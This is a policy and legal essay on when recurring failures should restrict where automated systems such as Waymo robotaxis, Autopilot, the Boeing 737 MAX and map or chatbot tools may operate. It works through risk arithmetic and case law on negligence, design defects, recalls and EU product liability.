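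A company can correct a wrong map record once for everybody. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so a complaint about one imaginary canyon doesn't prevent the next one. But the developer can have the software look up every destination in a map database before recommending it. If a lookup costs a tenth of a cent, the $1 million example would justify it even for a one-in-a-billion risk. When the software can't find a place, it should tell the user and not offer directions.

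Looking up the name won't help when the place is real but dangerous that day. In spring 2025, rescuers near Vancouver helped two hikers who had planned their trip with Google Maps and ChatGPT and run into snow on Unnecessary Mountain in light shoes. A trip planner could have asked when they were going and what they would be wearing, and checked the snow conditions before suggesting a route. If it had no current information about the trail, it could have referred them to the local rescue team, who knew there was still snow on the mountain.

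## When should a known failure limit where a system may run?

Google could have stopped sending drivers over the missing bridge in Hickory without changing the rest of its map. Similarly, a robotaxi company whose cars repeatedly make one dangerous mistake can keep them out of situations where it happens and go on carrying passengers everywhere else.

### A worked example

Suppose that a company sorts its driving into three situations and knows how many injuries to expect per million miles in each. With invented numbers:

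| Situation | Share of driving | Injuries with human drivers | Injuries with robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 90% | 1 | 0.2 |
| Open freeways | 9% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Freeway work zones | 1% | 2 | 10 |

To find the total harm, we multiply each rate by its share of driving and add up the results:

- No robotaxis: 0.9 × 1 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 = 1.01
- Robotaxis everywhere: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.325
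- Robotaxis everywhere except work zones: 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.09 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.245

Full release cuts injuries by 68%, which the company could truthfully advertise, but keeping the cars out of work zones cuts injuries by 76%. Work zones make up 1% of the driving and account for 31% of the injuries under full release.

Comparing 0.325 with 1.01 helps in deciding whether to have robotaxis at all, but not whether they should drive through work zones, because the company can keep the benefits on city streets either way. The decision about work zones depends on the figures 10 and 2.

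The restriction works only if the company recognises a work zone before its cars reach it. If it recognised only half of them, the total would be 0.285, which is still better than full release. False alarms also reduce the benefit, because each one gives a human driver a trip that a robotaxi would have made more safely. If the company recognised every work zone but lost more than about 10% of its other driving to false alarms, full release would be safer.

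A company that can't tell where the work zones are could keep its robotaxis off freeways altogether. If human drivers took over all the freeway miles, the total would be 0.29, so even this crude restriction is better than full release. If the robotaxis instead carried the same passengers on city streets, and those trips were 30% longer, the total would be 0.206, the lowest of all. In practice, some passengers would refuse the slower trip and drive themselves, so the total would probably fall between 0.206 and 0.29.

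The fallback also has to be safer than carrying on. If the robotaxis reacted to cones by stopping in a traffic lane, and this led to 15 injuries per million miles, the total would rise to 0.375 and the precaution would have made the cars more dangerous.

### School buses

Waymo designed its cars to get out of the way of buses and other vehicles that need to get through. In August 2025 it produced a software release that changed how the cars predict what other vehicles will do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its stop arm was still out. This supports Missy Cummings's suggestion that a flawed update was to blame.

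Most of the fleet had the new software by mid-September. Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, and its engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided to release a repair ahead of schedule, and Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November. When Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December, it was therefore giving formal notice of a repair it had already made. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

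Waymo took eight weeks from the first known case to repair its fleet, which is quick. But by 30 October at the latest, it had diagnosed the fault and had a repair on the way, while unrepaired cars were still on the streets at school hours. A restriction would have been easiest to justify then, because it would have lasted less than three weeks.

Transport Topics reported in *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* that the Austin school district's lawyer was alarmed by five violations after Waymo's letter of assurance of 5 November. The letter was premature, because Waymo only began installing the repair that day and took 12 more days to reach every car. The five violations therefore may not mean that the repair failed.

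Later violations are harder to explain this way. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether an earlier repair was adequate. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The word "most" is too vague to show how well the repair worked. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the repair, and roughly 35 school weeks passed between then and the query. If the repair had changed nothing, about 80% of the incidents would have come after it. A bare majority would suggest that the repair prevented a good many violations, while 90% would suggest that it achieved very little. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo was getting more than one citation a week. Waymo says it has had none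 since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). If police are still looking as hard as before, the cars have probably improved a lot.

At least one violation after the repair had a different cause. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus on 12 January 2026, then passed it after a remote worker gave the car a wrong answer. Waymo's repair couldn't have prevented this, because it addressed cases where the software classified the car as being in the way.

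A restriction doesn't depend on finding the right cause. A car kept away from school buses can't pass one illegally, whether the problem is the prediction software, a remote worker or something nobody has found yet. Testing is less reliable in this respect. In a document published by the Oregon Legislature, a school official describes lending Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test, after which its cars had "another two or three violations".

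### Was Austin's request reasonable?

School districts in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, according to Education Week. Waymo declined. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company said it believed its repaired cars handled school buses better than human drivers did. A rough calculation suggests that Waymo had a reasonable argument against the full request, but a weaker one for doing nothing.

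Suppose Waymo drives 200,000 miles a week in Austin and stops for four hours every school day. Over a 36-week school year, it would drive about 860,000 fewer miles. Across all its cities, Waymo has about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. At that rate, if people drove all those miles instead, they would have 2.7 more injury crashes a year than Waymo would.

The district had documented 23 violations by late January, which suggests perhaps 40 over a full school year. At that pace, the restriction would prevent more injuries than it caused only if at least one violation in 15 injured someone. That injury rate seems much too high, especially since Waymo told NHTSA that its cars could still detect and avoid pedestrians while passing a bus.

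But most injury crashes are minor, and a car that hits a child getting off a bus may kill the child. If such an injury is ten times as bad as the average one, the threshold falls to one violation in 150. Waymo could also have avoided only the streets where buses were due to stop. If those streets account for a tenth of its driving at those hours, the threshold falls further, to one in 1,500. Waymo's cars also drive many miles without passengers, and nobody would have to drive those miles instead.

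Based on these partly invented figures, the sensible restriction was much narrower than the one the district requested. School buses follow timetables, so the district could have told Waymo where and when to expect them.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water on a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit and drove in at reduced speed. Waymo was able to restrict its fleet the same day. It explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads at times and places where flooding was more likely. It later recalled 3,791 vehicles, with this restriction as the interim remedy while engineers worked on a permanent one.

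### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with road works lasted longer. This table combines the account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with reports of the November recalls:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has changed how it handles closures |
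| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into active work zones in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software on 3,871 vehicles and starts returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October – 6 November | Waymo cars enter closed freeway lanes eight times |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
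| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California's freeway ban takes effect |
| 17 November | News outlets report that Waymo has stopped freeway driving nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

Waymo's two November recalls appear to cover its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo has no permanent repair for that yet, so it is keeping the vehicles off freeways in the meantime. The other followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the software for that problem on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

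Waymo says in its defence that nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents, that the circumstances were unusual and that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It argued similarly when it announced the school-bus recall, saying that its cars had a twelfth as many injury crashes with pedestrians as human drivers (Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025)).

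The absence of injuries is good news but weak evidence. Suppose each entry into a closed lane has the same chance of ending in a collision. If that chance were 24%, there would still be a 5% chance of getting through 11 entries without one:

0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05

So the record since October rules out only a collision chance above about one in four, and we would expect the chance to be much lower than that anyway. The evidence is even weaker because several of the cars entered the same closure, and crew members and parked machinery may have been well away from the lanes on those days.

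According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the California DMV relied instead on the fact that the problem had come back after earlier corrections. Waymo's own filings contain stronger evidence for this argument than the DMV presented. Waymo corrected the problem after the Phoenix incidents in April, in June and on 6 November, and its cars drove into closed lanes after each correction.

These may have been different faults. Waymo's cars in Phoenix missed signs on ramps, whereas those in the Bay Area drove between cones, partly because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Each correction may therefore have fixed the fault it was meant for. The June software also made the cars slow down when they might be in a work zone, which should make any collision less severe. But a road worker is in about the same danger whichever fault sends a car through the cones, and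 after three corrections, the DMV had good reason to doubt that a fourth would be enough.

The order covers only California. Waymo had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was right to stop outside California too, because its cars would have the same trouble recognising cones there. The restriction is still fairly small, since Waymo's service on surface streets continues.

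### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Nine days later, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for handling this kind of failure. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

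The FAA estimated that without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The estimate became public at a congressional hearing in December 2019. A second 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, had already crashed on 10 March 2019 after MCAS again responded to a faulty sensor. All 157 people on board died, and regulators around the world grounded the model within days.

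The estimate of 15 fatal accidents was a weaker reason to ground the plane at once than it sounds, because it covered decades of flying by a fleet that Boeing had mostly not built yet, and the FAA expected a fix within months. Suppose the full fleet would have been 5,000 planes, each flying for 30 years. The estimate then works out at 15 accidents in 150,000 plane-years, or one in 10,000. Between the two crashes, about 300 planes flew for a little over four months, or 110 plane-years, so the chance of an accident in that time would have been only about 1%.

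The FAA had good reason to doubt that number, though if the number was right, the decision to keep flying was at least defensible. When the Lion Air plane crashed, airlines had been flying the 737 MAX for 17 months and had about 240 of them, which adds up to fewer than 200 plane-years. At one accident in 10,000 plane-years, the chance of a crash by then was no more than 2%, so either the airlines had been very unlucky or the estimate was much too low.

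One crash in 200 plane-years would imply a 42% chance of another before March. That figure is also unreliable, because it rests on a single crash and the new instructions should have reduced the risk. The true chance was probably between 1% and 42%, but a regulator that gave even modest weight to the higher figure should have been very worried about the next few months.

The instructions were a poor substitute for a restriction. The Ethiopian crew cut power to the motor that moves the tail surface, as the instructions advised, but then struggled to move the surface by hand. The power later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

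Airlines also had a good fallback. Older 737s, which have no MCAS, and other airliners could have carried many of the passengers. Grounding the 737 MAX would have been expensive and caused some cancellations, but it would not have forced many people to travel in a more dangerous way. The relevant status quo was ordinary air travel, which was already extremely safe.

### What should lead to a restriction?

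The FAA had seen only one crash and no failed repair when it decided to let the 737 MAX keep flying. Waymo had seen dozens of dangerous incidents on freeways and around school buses, but no deaths or serious injuries from them. So it would be a mistake to require that a failure be both frequent and deadly before restricting a system.

What a restriction has to outweigh is its cost. A company or regulator can compare that cost with the harm it expects before a repair works:

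number of incidents expected × chance that each one injures someone × severity of the injury

Repetition matters because it raises the expected number of incidents and makes that estimate more certain. A failure that happened seven times on one day in May is likely to recur unless something changes, while a single odd incident may never happen again. But if the worst plausible result is many deaths, one incident can be enough to justify limiting where the system runs.

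A failed repair matters because the company has usually underestimated how long the danger will last. If Waymo had been right in June, the danger on freeways would have ended within days. After a repair fails, the company should expect more incidents before it finds a repair that works, and have less confidence in the tests that led it to think the problem was solved.

How much a restriction would limit a system's use depends mainly on how easily the system can avoid the situation in which it fails. A robotaxi can take another road, but avoiding police officers directing traffic would be almost impossible, because they may turn up at any intersection after a crash or a power cut.

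| Failure | Incidents | Worst plausible result | Ease of avoidance | Failed repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded fast roads | One described in the recall | Car loses control in deep water | Fairly easy, using forecasts and maps | None known |
| School buses | 23 in Austin by January 2026 | Death of a child | Fairly easy at known stops | Yes, at least partly |
| Closed freeway lanes | 24 from April to November | Death of several road workers | Easy, by leaving freeways | Yes, repeatedly |
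| Officers directing traffic | One collision described in the recall | Crash at an intersection | Very hard | None known |
| 737 MAX | One crash before the FAA's decision | Death of everyone on board | Easy but expensive, using other planes | Not yet |

This supports the restriction Waymo adopted for floods after one incident, the one California imposed after many incidents, and a narrow restriction around school buses. For failures involving officers directing traffic, a software repair with close monitoring makes more sense than a restriction.

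Too many restrictions can do more harm than good. With the invented numbers at the start, giving up about 10% of ordinary driving cancels the whole benefit of avoiding work zones. An overcautious regulator could easily reach that total by adding a dozen small restrictions that each sound reasonable, so someone should review the restrictions regularly and remove those that no longer prevent much harm.

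### When the fallback is dangerous

A company can impose a restriction before a trip starts by planning a route without freeways, so the car never has to do anything unusual. The situation is much harder to handle if the car is already on the freeway when it detects that it can't continue.

Regulations usually require such a car to bring itself to a stop with as little risk as possible, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that this condition is only the least risky one available and isn't necessarily safe. A car stopped on a narrow shoulder in fog may still be in serious danger. They list nearly 30 reasons a car might have to stop, including road works with special signals, sudden ice and a lost radio connection.

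Somebody then has to decide whether the car should stay there or move. Kröger and Brettin found little about this in rules and standards, though one standard requires a person to be involved before the car sets off again. That person may have been bored for hours, be responsible for several cars and see only part of the scene. Kröger and Brettin think mistakes are likely, at least until the staff gain experience.

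In the Austin case in January, for example, the Waymo had correctly stopped. It was empty, so waiting another minute would have delayed only the drivers behind it, but one wrong answer was enough to send it past the bus.

Waymo could make this kind of mistake less likely by letting one worker tell the car to wait, but requiring two to agree before it moves. A worker who wrongly says that a bus has its signals on only makes the car wait for no reason, while one who wrongly says they are off may cause it to hit a child. If each worker were wrong once in 100 cases, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only once in 10,000. The errors wouldn't be fully independent if both workers were looking at the same blurry picture, but a second opinion would still help.

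The changes Waymo made in June also allow more remote help when a car enters a freeway work zone. This could get the car out sooner, but a remote worker may need several seconds to understand the scene, and a car at 60 mph travels 88 feet every second. It would be far better to slow the car before contacting a remote worker.

A system can sometimes keep running with reduced abilities instead of stopping. Kröger and Brettin cite work on restricted operating domains, which let a damaged car keep using some roads, and on narrow domains for rare conditions, in which a car drives more slowly in freezing weather. In the worked example, a robotaxi that drove very slowly through work zones and caused three injuries per million miles there instead of 10 would bring the total down to 0.255, almost as low as if it were kept out of them entirely.

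### Expanding in stages

A company can also start with a small operating domain and enlarge it as evidence comes in. Waymo has partly done this. The California DMV approved changes to its operating domain in March and November 2025, and each time Waymo wrote to the state's Public Utilities Commission that same month asking to go ahead. It also returned to Bay Area freeways in stages, about five weeks after it first resumed freeway driving elsewhere, judging by the date of Barmann's report.

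Suppose a hidden fault causes one dangerous incident in every 10,000 freeway trips, and the company needs a week to notice the fault and react. If it starts with 100,000 trips a week, it should expect about 10 incidents in that week, compared with only 0.1 if it starts with 1,000. But at 1,000 trips a week, the first incident would take ten weeks to appear on average, so a company that stayed small would learn slowly.

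It can get around this by growing tenfold at each stage. By the zero-failure rule for driverless miles, three clean weeks at each size would rule out these faults with 95% confidence:

| Stage | Trips per week | Clean trips after three weeks | Faults ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3,000 | More often than 1 in 1,000 trips |
| 2 | 10,000 | 30,000 | More often than 1 in 10,000 trips |
| 3 | 100,000 | 300,000 | More often than 1 in 100,000 trips |

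The whole process takes nine weeks. The company would probably find the fault in the second stage, when there would be about one incident a week instead of 10.

However, 30,000 trips on open freeways would show almost nothing about how the cars handle closed lanes. The company has to count how many closures its cars met, and they may not meet enough by chance. More than three months passed between the return to the freeways in June and 1 October, when the incidents in the November recall began. If there were no such incidents in those months, that record was falsely reassuring. The cars may have met fewer closures then, or later software may have reintroduced the fault.

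Supervised tests are even slower if Waymo waits for closures to occur. From 1 October to 9 November, the whole fleet had about two incidents a week, so it would need about 11 days without an incident to show that the rate had fallen. Fifty test cars, roughly 1% of the fleet, would need nearly three years. Waymo would do better to set up closures on a test track, varying the cones, signs, lighting and traffic. If the cars handled 300 of these without a failure, Waymo could be 95% confident that they would fail less than once in 100 similar closures. Real road crews would still sometimes set up closures unlike those in the tests.

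### Deciding in advance when to stop

A company that has just returned to the freeways has many reasons to explain away the next incident. Its engineers have spent months on the repair, passengers like the service, and each incident looks slightly different from the last. The company can guard against this by writing down beforehand which incidents count, how many it will accept, and what it will do when it reaches that limit.

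For instance, it might leave the freeways if its cars enter closed lanes twice within four weeks. Assuming that incidents occur independently at a steady rate, this table gives the chance that a four-week period leads to a halt:

| True rate of incidents | Halt after one incident | Halt after two incidents |
|---|---|---|
| One every ten weeks | 33% | 6% |
| One every two weeks | 86% | 59% |
| Two a week | Over 99% | Over 99% |

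If the company considers one incident every ten weeks acceptable, the two-incident rule looks better because it rarely causes an unnecessary halt. Still, with a 6% chance in each four-week period, at least one unnecessary halt is more likely than not over a year. That might be tolerable, since the cars can keep running on city streets. If not, the company could use a stricter rule for the first few months after a repair, when it has the least evidence that the repair works, and a looser one later.

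Either rule would have taken Waymo's cars off the freeways in the autumn. The cars entered closed lanes eight times in just over five weeks, so at least two of those incidents must have been within four weeks of each other. Even the two-incident rule would therefore have applied before 9 November. Instead, Waymo updated its software on 6 November and kept its cars on the road. Three days later, three more of them entered lanes closed off with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*).

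Companies need a faster rule for individual roads. Five Waymos entered work zones in Phoenix on the same day in April, and seven did so in the Bay Area on one day in May. When one car drives through cones, the company should close that stretch to the rest of the fleet within minutes, before it knows why it happened. This would cause a few detours and could prevent most of the repeat entries on days like these.

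The rule should also set the conditions for the cars' return. California's ban ends when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action, but the DMV hasn't published a figure for what counts as effective. It could require a set number of successful test closures, then allow a limited return with a strict incident limit. That would give Waymo a definite target and make it harder for the DMV to keep the ban merely because lifting it might be embarrassing.

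Someone other than the company should count at least some of the incidents. If a company has to halt its service whenever it reports two incidents, its staff may be tempted to decide that the second one doesn't qualify. Austin's school buses carry cameras, so the district could count violations without relying on Waymo. Highway patrols and road crews could count incidents involving closed lanes.

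## What does the law accept as an excuse?

A company can write its own rules for when to stop, but after someone is hurt, a court or regulator decides whether it did enough. The company may argue that its system is safer on average than what it replaces, or that it could not have known about the error. How far these excuses work depends on the legal test:

| Legal test | Does "safer on average" help? | Does "we could not have known" help? |
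|---|---|---|
| Negligence (US) | Very little | Yes, if a careful company would not have foreseen that kind of harm |
| Design defect (most US states) | Only if the proposed alternative is more dangerous overall | Usually |
| Failure to warn (US) | Very little | Usually |
| Vehicle recall (US) | Very little | No |
| Product liability (EU) | Not by itself | Only if nobody could have discovered the defect, and not in every country |

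### Reasonable care

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner was partly to blame when the barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank. The owner's attendant had gone ashore. Hand reasoned that leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

Juries rarely do this calculation, because judges usually ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done. But the formula shows why being safe on average is a poor excuse for omitting a precaution. All three quantities concern that precaution, so the good the company does elsewhere doesn't count.

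Suppose a map company needs 42 people to check reports of deadly roads, as in the rough estimate for Google, and pays them $60,000 a year each. The checks would cost about $2.5 million a year. If preventing a death is worth $13 million, they are worthwhile if they save one person every five years. The app may save many more people by guiding ambulances, but it would do that with or without the checks.

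Ignorance is a better excuse, because the formula includes only harm that the company could reasonably have foreseen. But harm still counts if the company could reasonably have foreseen that kind of harm, even if it couldn't have foreseen the exact accident.

A company can also point out that its competitors were no more careful, which helps its defense but doesn't settle the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats lost two barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

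### A safer version of the same product

Someone who sues over a product's design must usually show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. Courts therefore compare the product with a safer version of it. If a weaker airbag would have protected everyone, a manufacturer of the original airbags couldn't answer the parents of a child harmed by one just by saying that cars without airbags killed more people.

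Average safety does matter when the alternative is also dangerous. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which many courts follow, says that showing an alternative design would have saved the injured person isn't enough if that design would have introduced equal or greater dangers. If weaker airbags had led to more deaths among unbelted adults than they prevented among children, the manufacturer would have had a good defence.

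### Benavides v. Tesla

A lawsuit over Autopilot, Tesla's system for assisting an attentive driver, tested several of these rules. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator to go 62 mph, above the system's 45 mph limit for that road, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. His Model S ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

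In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, Marquette University Law School (2025) reported. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) explains why Tesla's excuses didn't end the case before trial. Judge Beth Bloom had to decide only whether a reasonable jury could side with the victims, so the order doesn't show which arguments persuaded the jurors.

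According to the owner's manual, Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let McGee use it on a two-lane county road. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla should have blocked it there, as General Motors already did with its own system.

They also said that Tesla did too little about inattentive drivers. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" in three months for ignoring the car's prompts, including one on his last drive. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that a strikeout disabled Autopilot only until the driver shifted into park and back into drive. One of the victims' experts proposed disabling the steering feature for a week after three strikeouts. McGee was getting nearly two a week, so he would soon have lost the feature.

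After the verdict, Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn it, using a version of the "better than the status quo" argument. Tesla said that a safety feature might tempt a few drivers to be reckless but would protect many more people, and that holding the company liable would deter progress and lead to more deaths. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) added that if cars braked automatically for objects outside their lane, they would sometimes brake unnecessarily and be hit from behind.

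That is a reasonable answer to the victims' proposal for more automatic braking, because false braking is a new danger, but it's a poor answer to their other proposals. Tesla could have kept Autopilot off county roads without giving up whatever good it did on highways.

The worry that liability will deter progress is more serious. A company can be sued by the people its system injures, but it gets no payment from the people it saves. If the damages are large and unpredictable enough, a carmaker may leave out a feature that would have saved lives overall. This is a good reason to limit damages or make the rules clearer, but a weaker reason to excuse a company that could have removed the danger cheaply.

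Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was the only cause of the crash. McGee admitted that he wasn't looking and could have avoided it. The victims' experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and that blocking Autopilot wouldn't have stopped him from pressing the accelerator.

This was probably Tesla's best argument, but Florida law allows an accident to have more than one cause. The judge ruled that a jury could reasonably find that Autopilot had made McGee complacent. McGee had testified that he thought of it as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

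Florida's tests also cover misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Tesla had recorded McGee's misuse in his own car. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers limit systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla maintains that NHTSA, the agency that regulates carmakers, rejected that advice. Even so, by 2019 Tesla could hardly claim that no one had foreseen drivers using Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for.

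The manual contained several pages of warnings, which McGee had not read. In Florida, not reading the warnings normally defeats a claim that they were inadequate. But drivers had to find the manual on the car's touchscreen, and Missy Cummings, another of the victims' experts, testified that it was hard to get to. The judge let the jury decide whether Tesla was to blame for McGee not reading the manual.

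The car also displayed messages telling drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. The judge considered these closer to instructions than warnings, because they didn't mention injury or death.

The last alert appeared 1.65 seconds before the crash. The car was then going 62 mph and was about 150 feet from the SUV, too close for even an attentive driver to stop. The car had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it never sounded an alarm about them.

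A company doesn't have to warn people about obvious dangers, and Tesla argued everyone knows that looking away from the road is dangerous. The judge replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to prevent a collision. That might not be obvious, partly because Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said in 2016 that its cars on Autopilot were already "safer than human drivers". Tesla had also published a safety report with a similar message.

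So the claim that Autopilot was safer than the status quo counted against Tesla. If a system depends on people paying attention, telling them how rarely it crashes may make them less attentive. The car did not belong to Benavides Leon or Angulo, so they could not have protected themselves by reading its manual.

Florida allows punitive damages against a carmaker only for a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. In February 2025 a state appeals court rejected them in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, because it considered the technology "state-of-the-art" and in line with industry standards. Judge Bloom thought the evidence in the Benavides case was stronger because it suggested that Tesla knew about the danger, that another manufacturer had avoided it, and that Tesla could have done the same.

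Florida law judges a design by the technical knowledge available when the manufacturer made it, so Tesla can't be liable for failing to use something invented in 2022. Tesla also argues that no car in 2019 had all the features the victims' experts wanted. But that describes what manufacturers chose to sell, and the tugboat owners could have made the same argument about radios.

The $200 million is weak evidence of how bad the jurors thought the design was, because they also heard that Tesla had mishandled data from the crash. Tesla says hearing this prejudiced them. But *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* (2026), an Electrek article openly critical of Tesla, reports that the judge sanctioned the company in October 2025 for "willful" violations over the data.

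In February 2026 the judge upheld the verdict and said the evidence "more than supported" it, Claims Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed. That July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. By Electrek's figures, that limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. Tesla would still owe about $170 million in all, nearly three times the settlement it refused.

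### Recalls

American law requires a recall when a defect creates an "unreasonable risk" to safety, even if no one has been hurt and the manufacturer wasn't careless. In *United States v. General Motors* (1977), a case about steering parts that broke in old Cadillacs, GM argued that the parts mostly failed at low speed and had caused few injuries. But the court sided with the government because a driver who suddenly can't steer is obviously in danger.

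The risk in question is the risk from the defect, however safe the rest of the car is. That is why Waymo has filed recalls for cars that have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do.

Not knowing about a defect at the time of release doesn't excuse a manufacturer either, because the purpose of a recall is to repair the cars, regardless of who was to blame. A manufacturer must tell NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a safety defect exists. Manufacturers can still argue about what counts as "unreasonable," and a single freak failure may not be enough to require a recall.

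A recall can also leave the main problem in place. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars after NHTSA concluded that Autopilot didn't do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla changed the software but did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA then opened a new investigation and noted 20 crashes since the recall, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida.

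### Is a map a product?

People injured by bad navigation can sue for negligence. They may have an easier case under product liability law, which can make a seller liable even if it was careful, but that law applies only if the map counts as a product.

American courts have treated aeronautical charts as products. In 1964 an airliner crashed on its approach to Las Vegas, killing all 29 people on board. The crew had a chart made by Jeppesen. The chart's numbers were correct, but its overhead view covered 15 miles and its side view only three, and the two appeared to be on the same scale. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), a federal appeals court upheld the finding that the chart was defective.

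*Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) went further. After a cargo plane flew into a mountain in Alaska, the same appeals court held Jeppesen liable even though its chart had accurately reproduced a landing procedure that the government had designed badly. So a chart company can't necessarily excuse an error by saying that it came from an official source.

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the court refused to extend this strict liability to books. Two people had picked and eaten mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. The judges compared a chart to a compass, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. They worried that holding publishers strictly liable for the ideas in books would make people afraid to share ideas. The court also held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's facts.

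A map app giving directions is much more like the chart. Drivers follow it turn by turn and usually have no time to check it. But courts have issued few rulings, mostly in favour of the companies.

In *Rosenberg v. Harwood* (2011), a Utah trial court dismissed a pedestrian's claim against Google. Google Maps had sent her along a busy road without a sidewalk, where a car hit her. The court held that Google owed her no duty of care. That ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere, and the case differs from Philip Paxson's because she could see that there was no sidewalk, while he probably couldn't see that there was no bridge.

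American law also protects websites from liability for information that other people provide. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), a federal appeals court held that this protected Google when it put fake locksmiths on its map. Google could try the same defence if a user added a road that doesn't exist. The defence would be less convincing if Google had kept its own record of a bridge after users correctly reported that the bridge was gone.

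Chatbots are harder to classify. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. By that reasoning, a patient's complaint about one wrong sentence on asthma is like the mushroom pickers' case, while a complaint that the developer never built in a check for emergencies is more like Aetna's.

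### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) removes much of this uncertainty by explicitly treating software, including cloud software, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs older ones. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

The new directive also covers digital services that a product needs to work, and gives the live traffic data in a navigation system as an example. Information alone is still not a product. *VI v. KRONE*, a 2021 case, concerned an Austrian newspaper that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the EU's highest court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product. A map app's routing software is clearly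 covered, but companies may still argue that a wrong entry in the map itself is only information.

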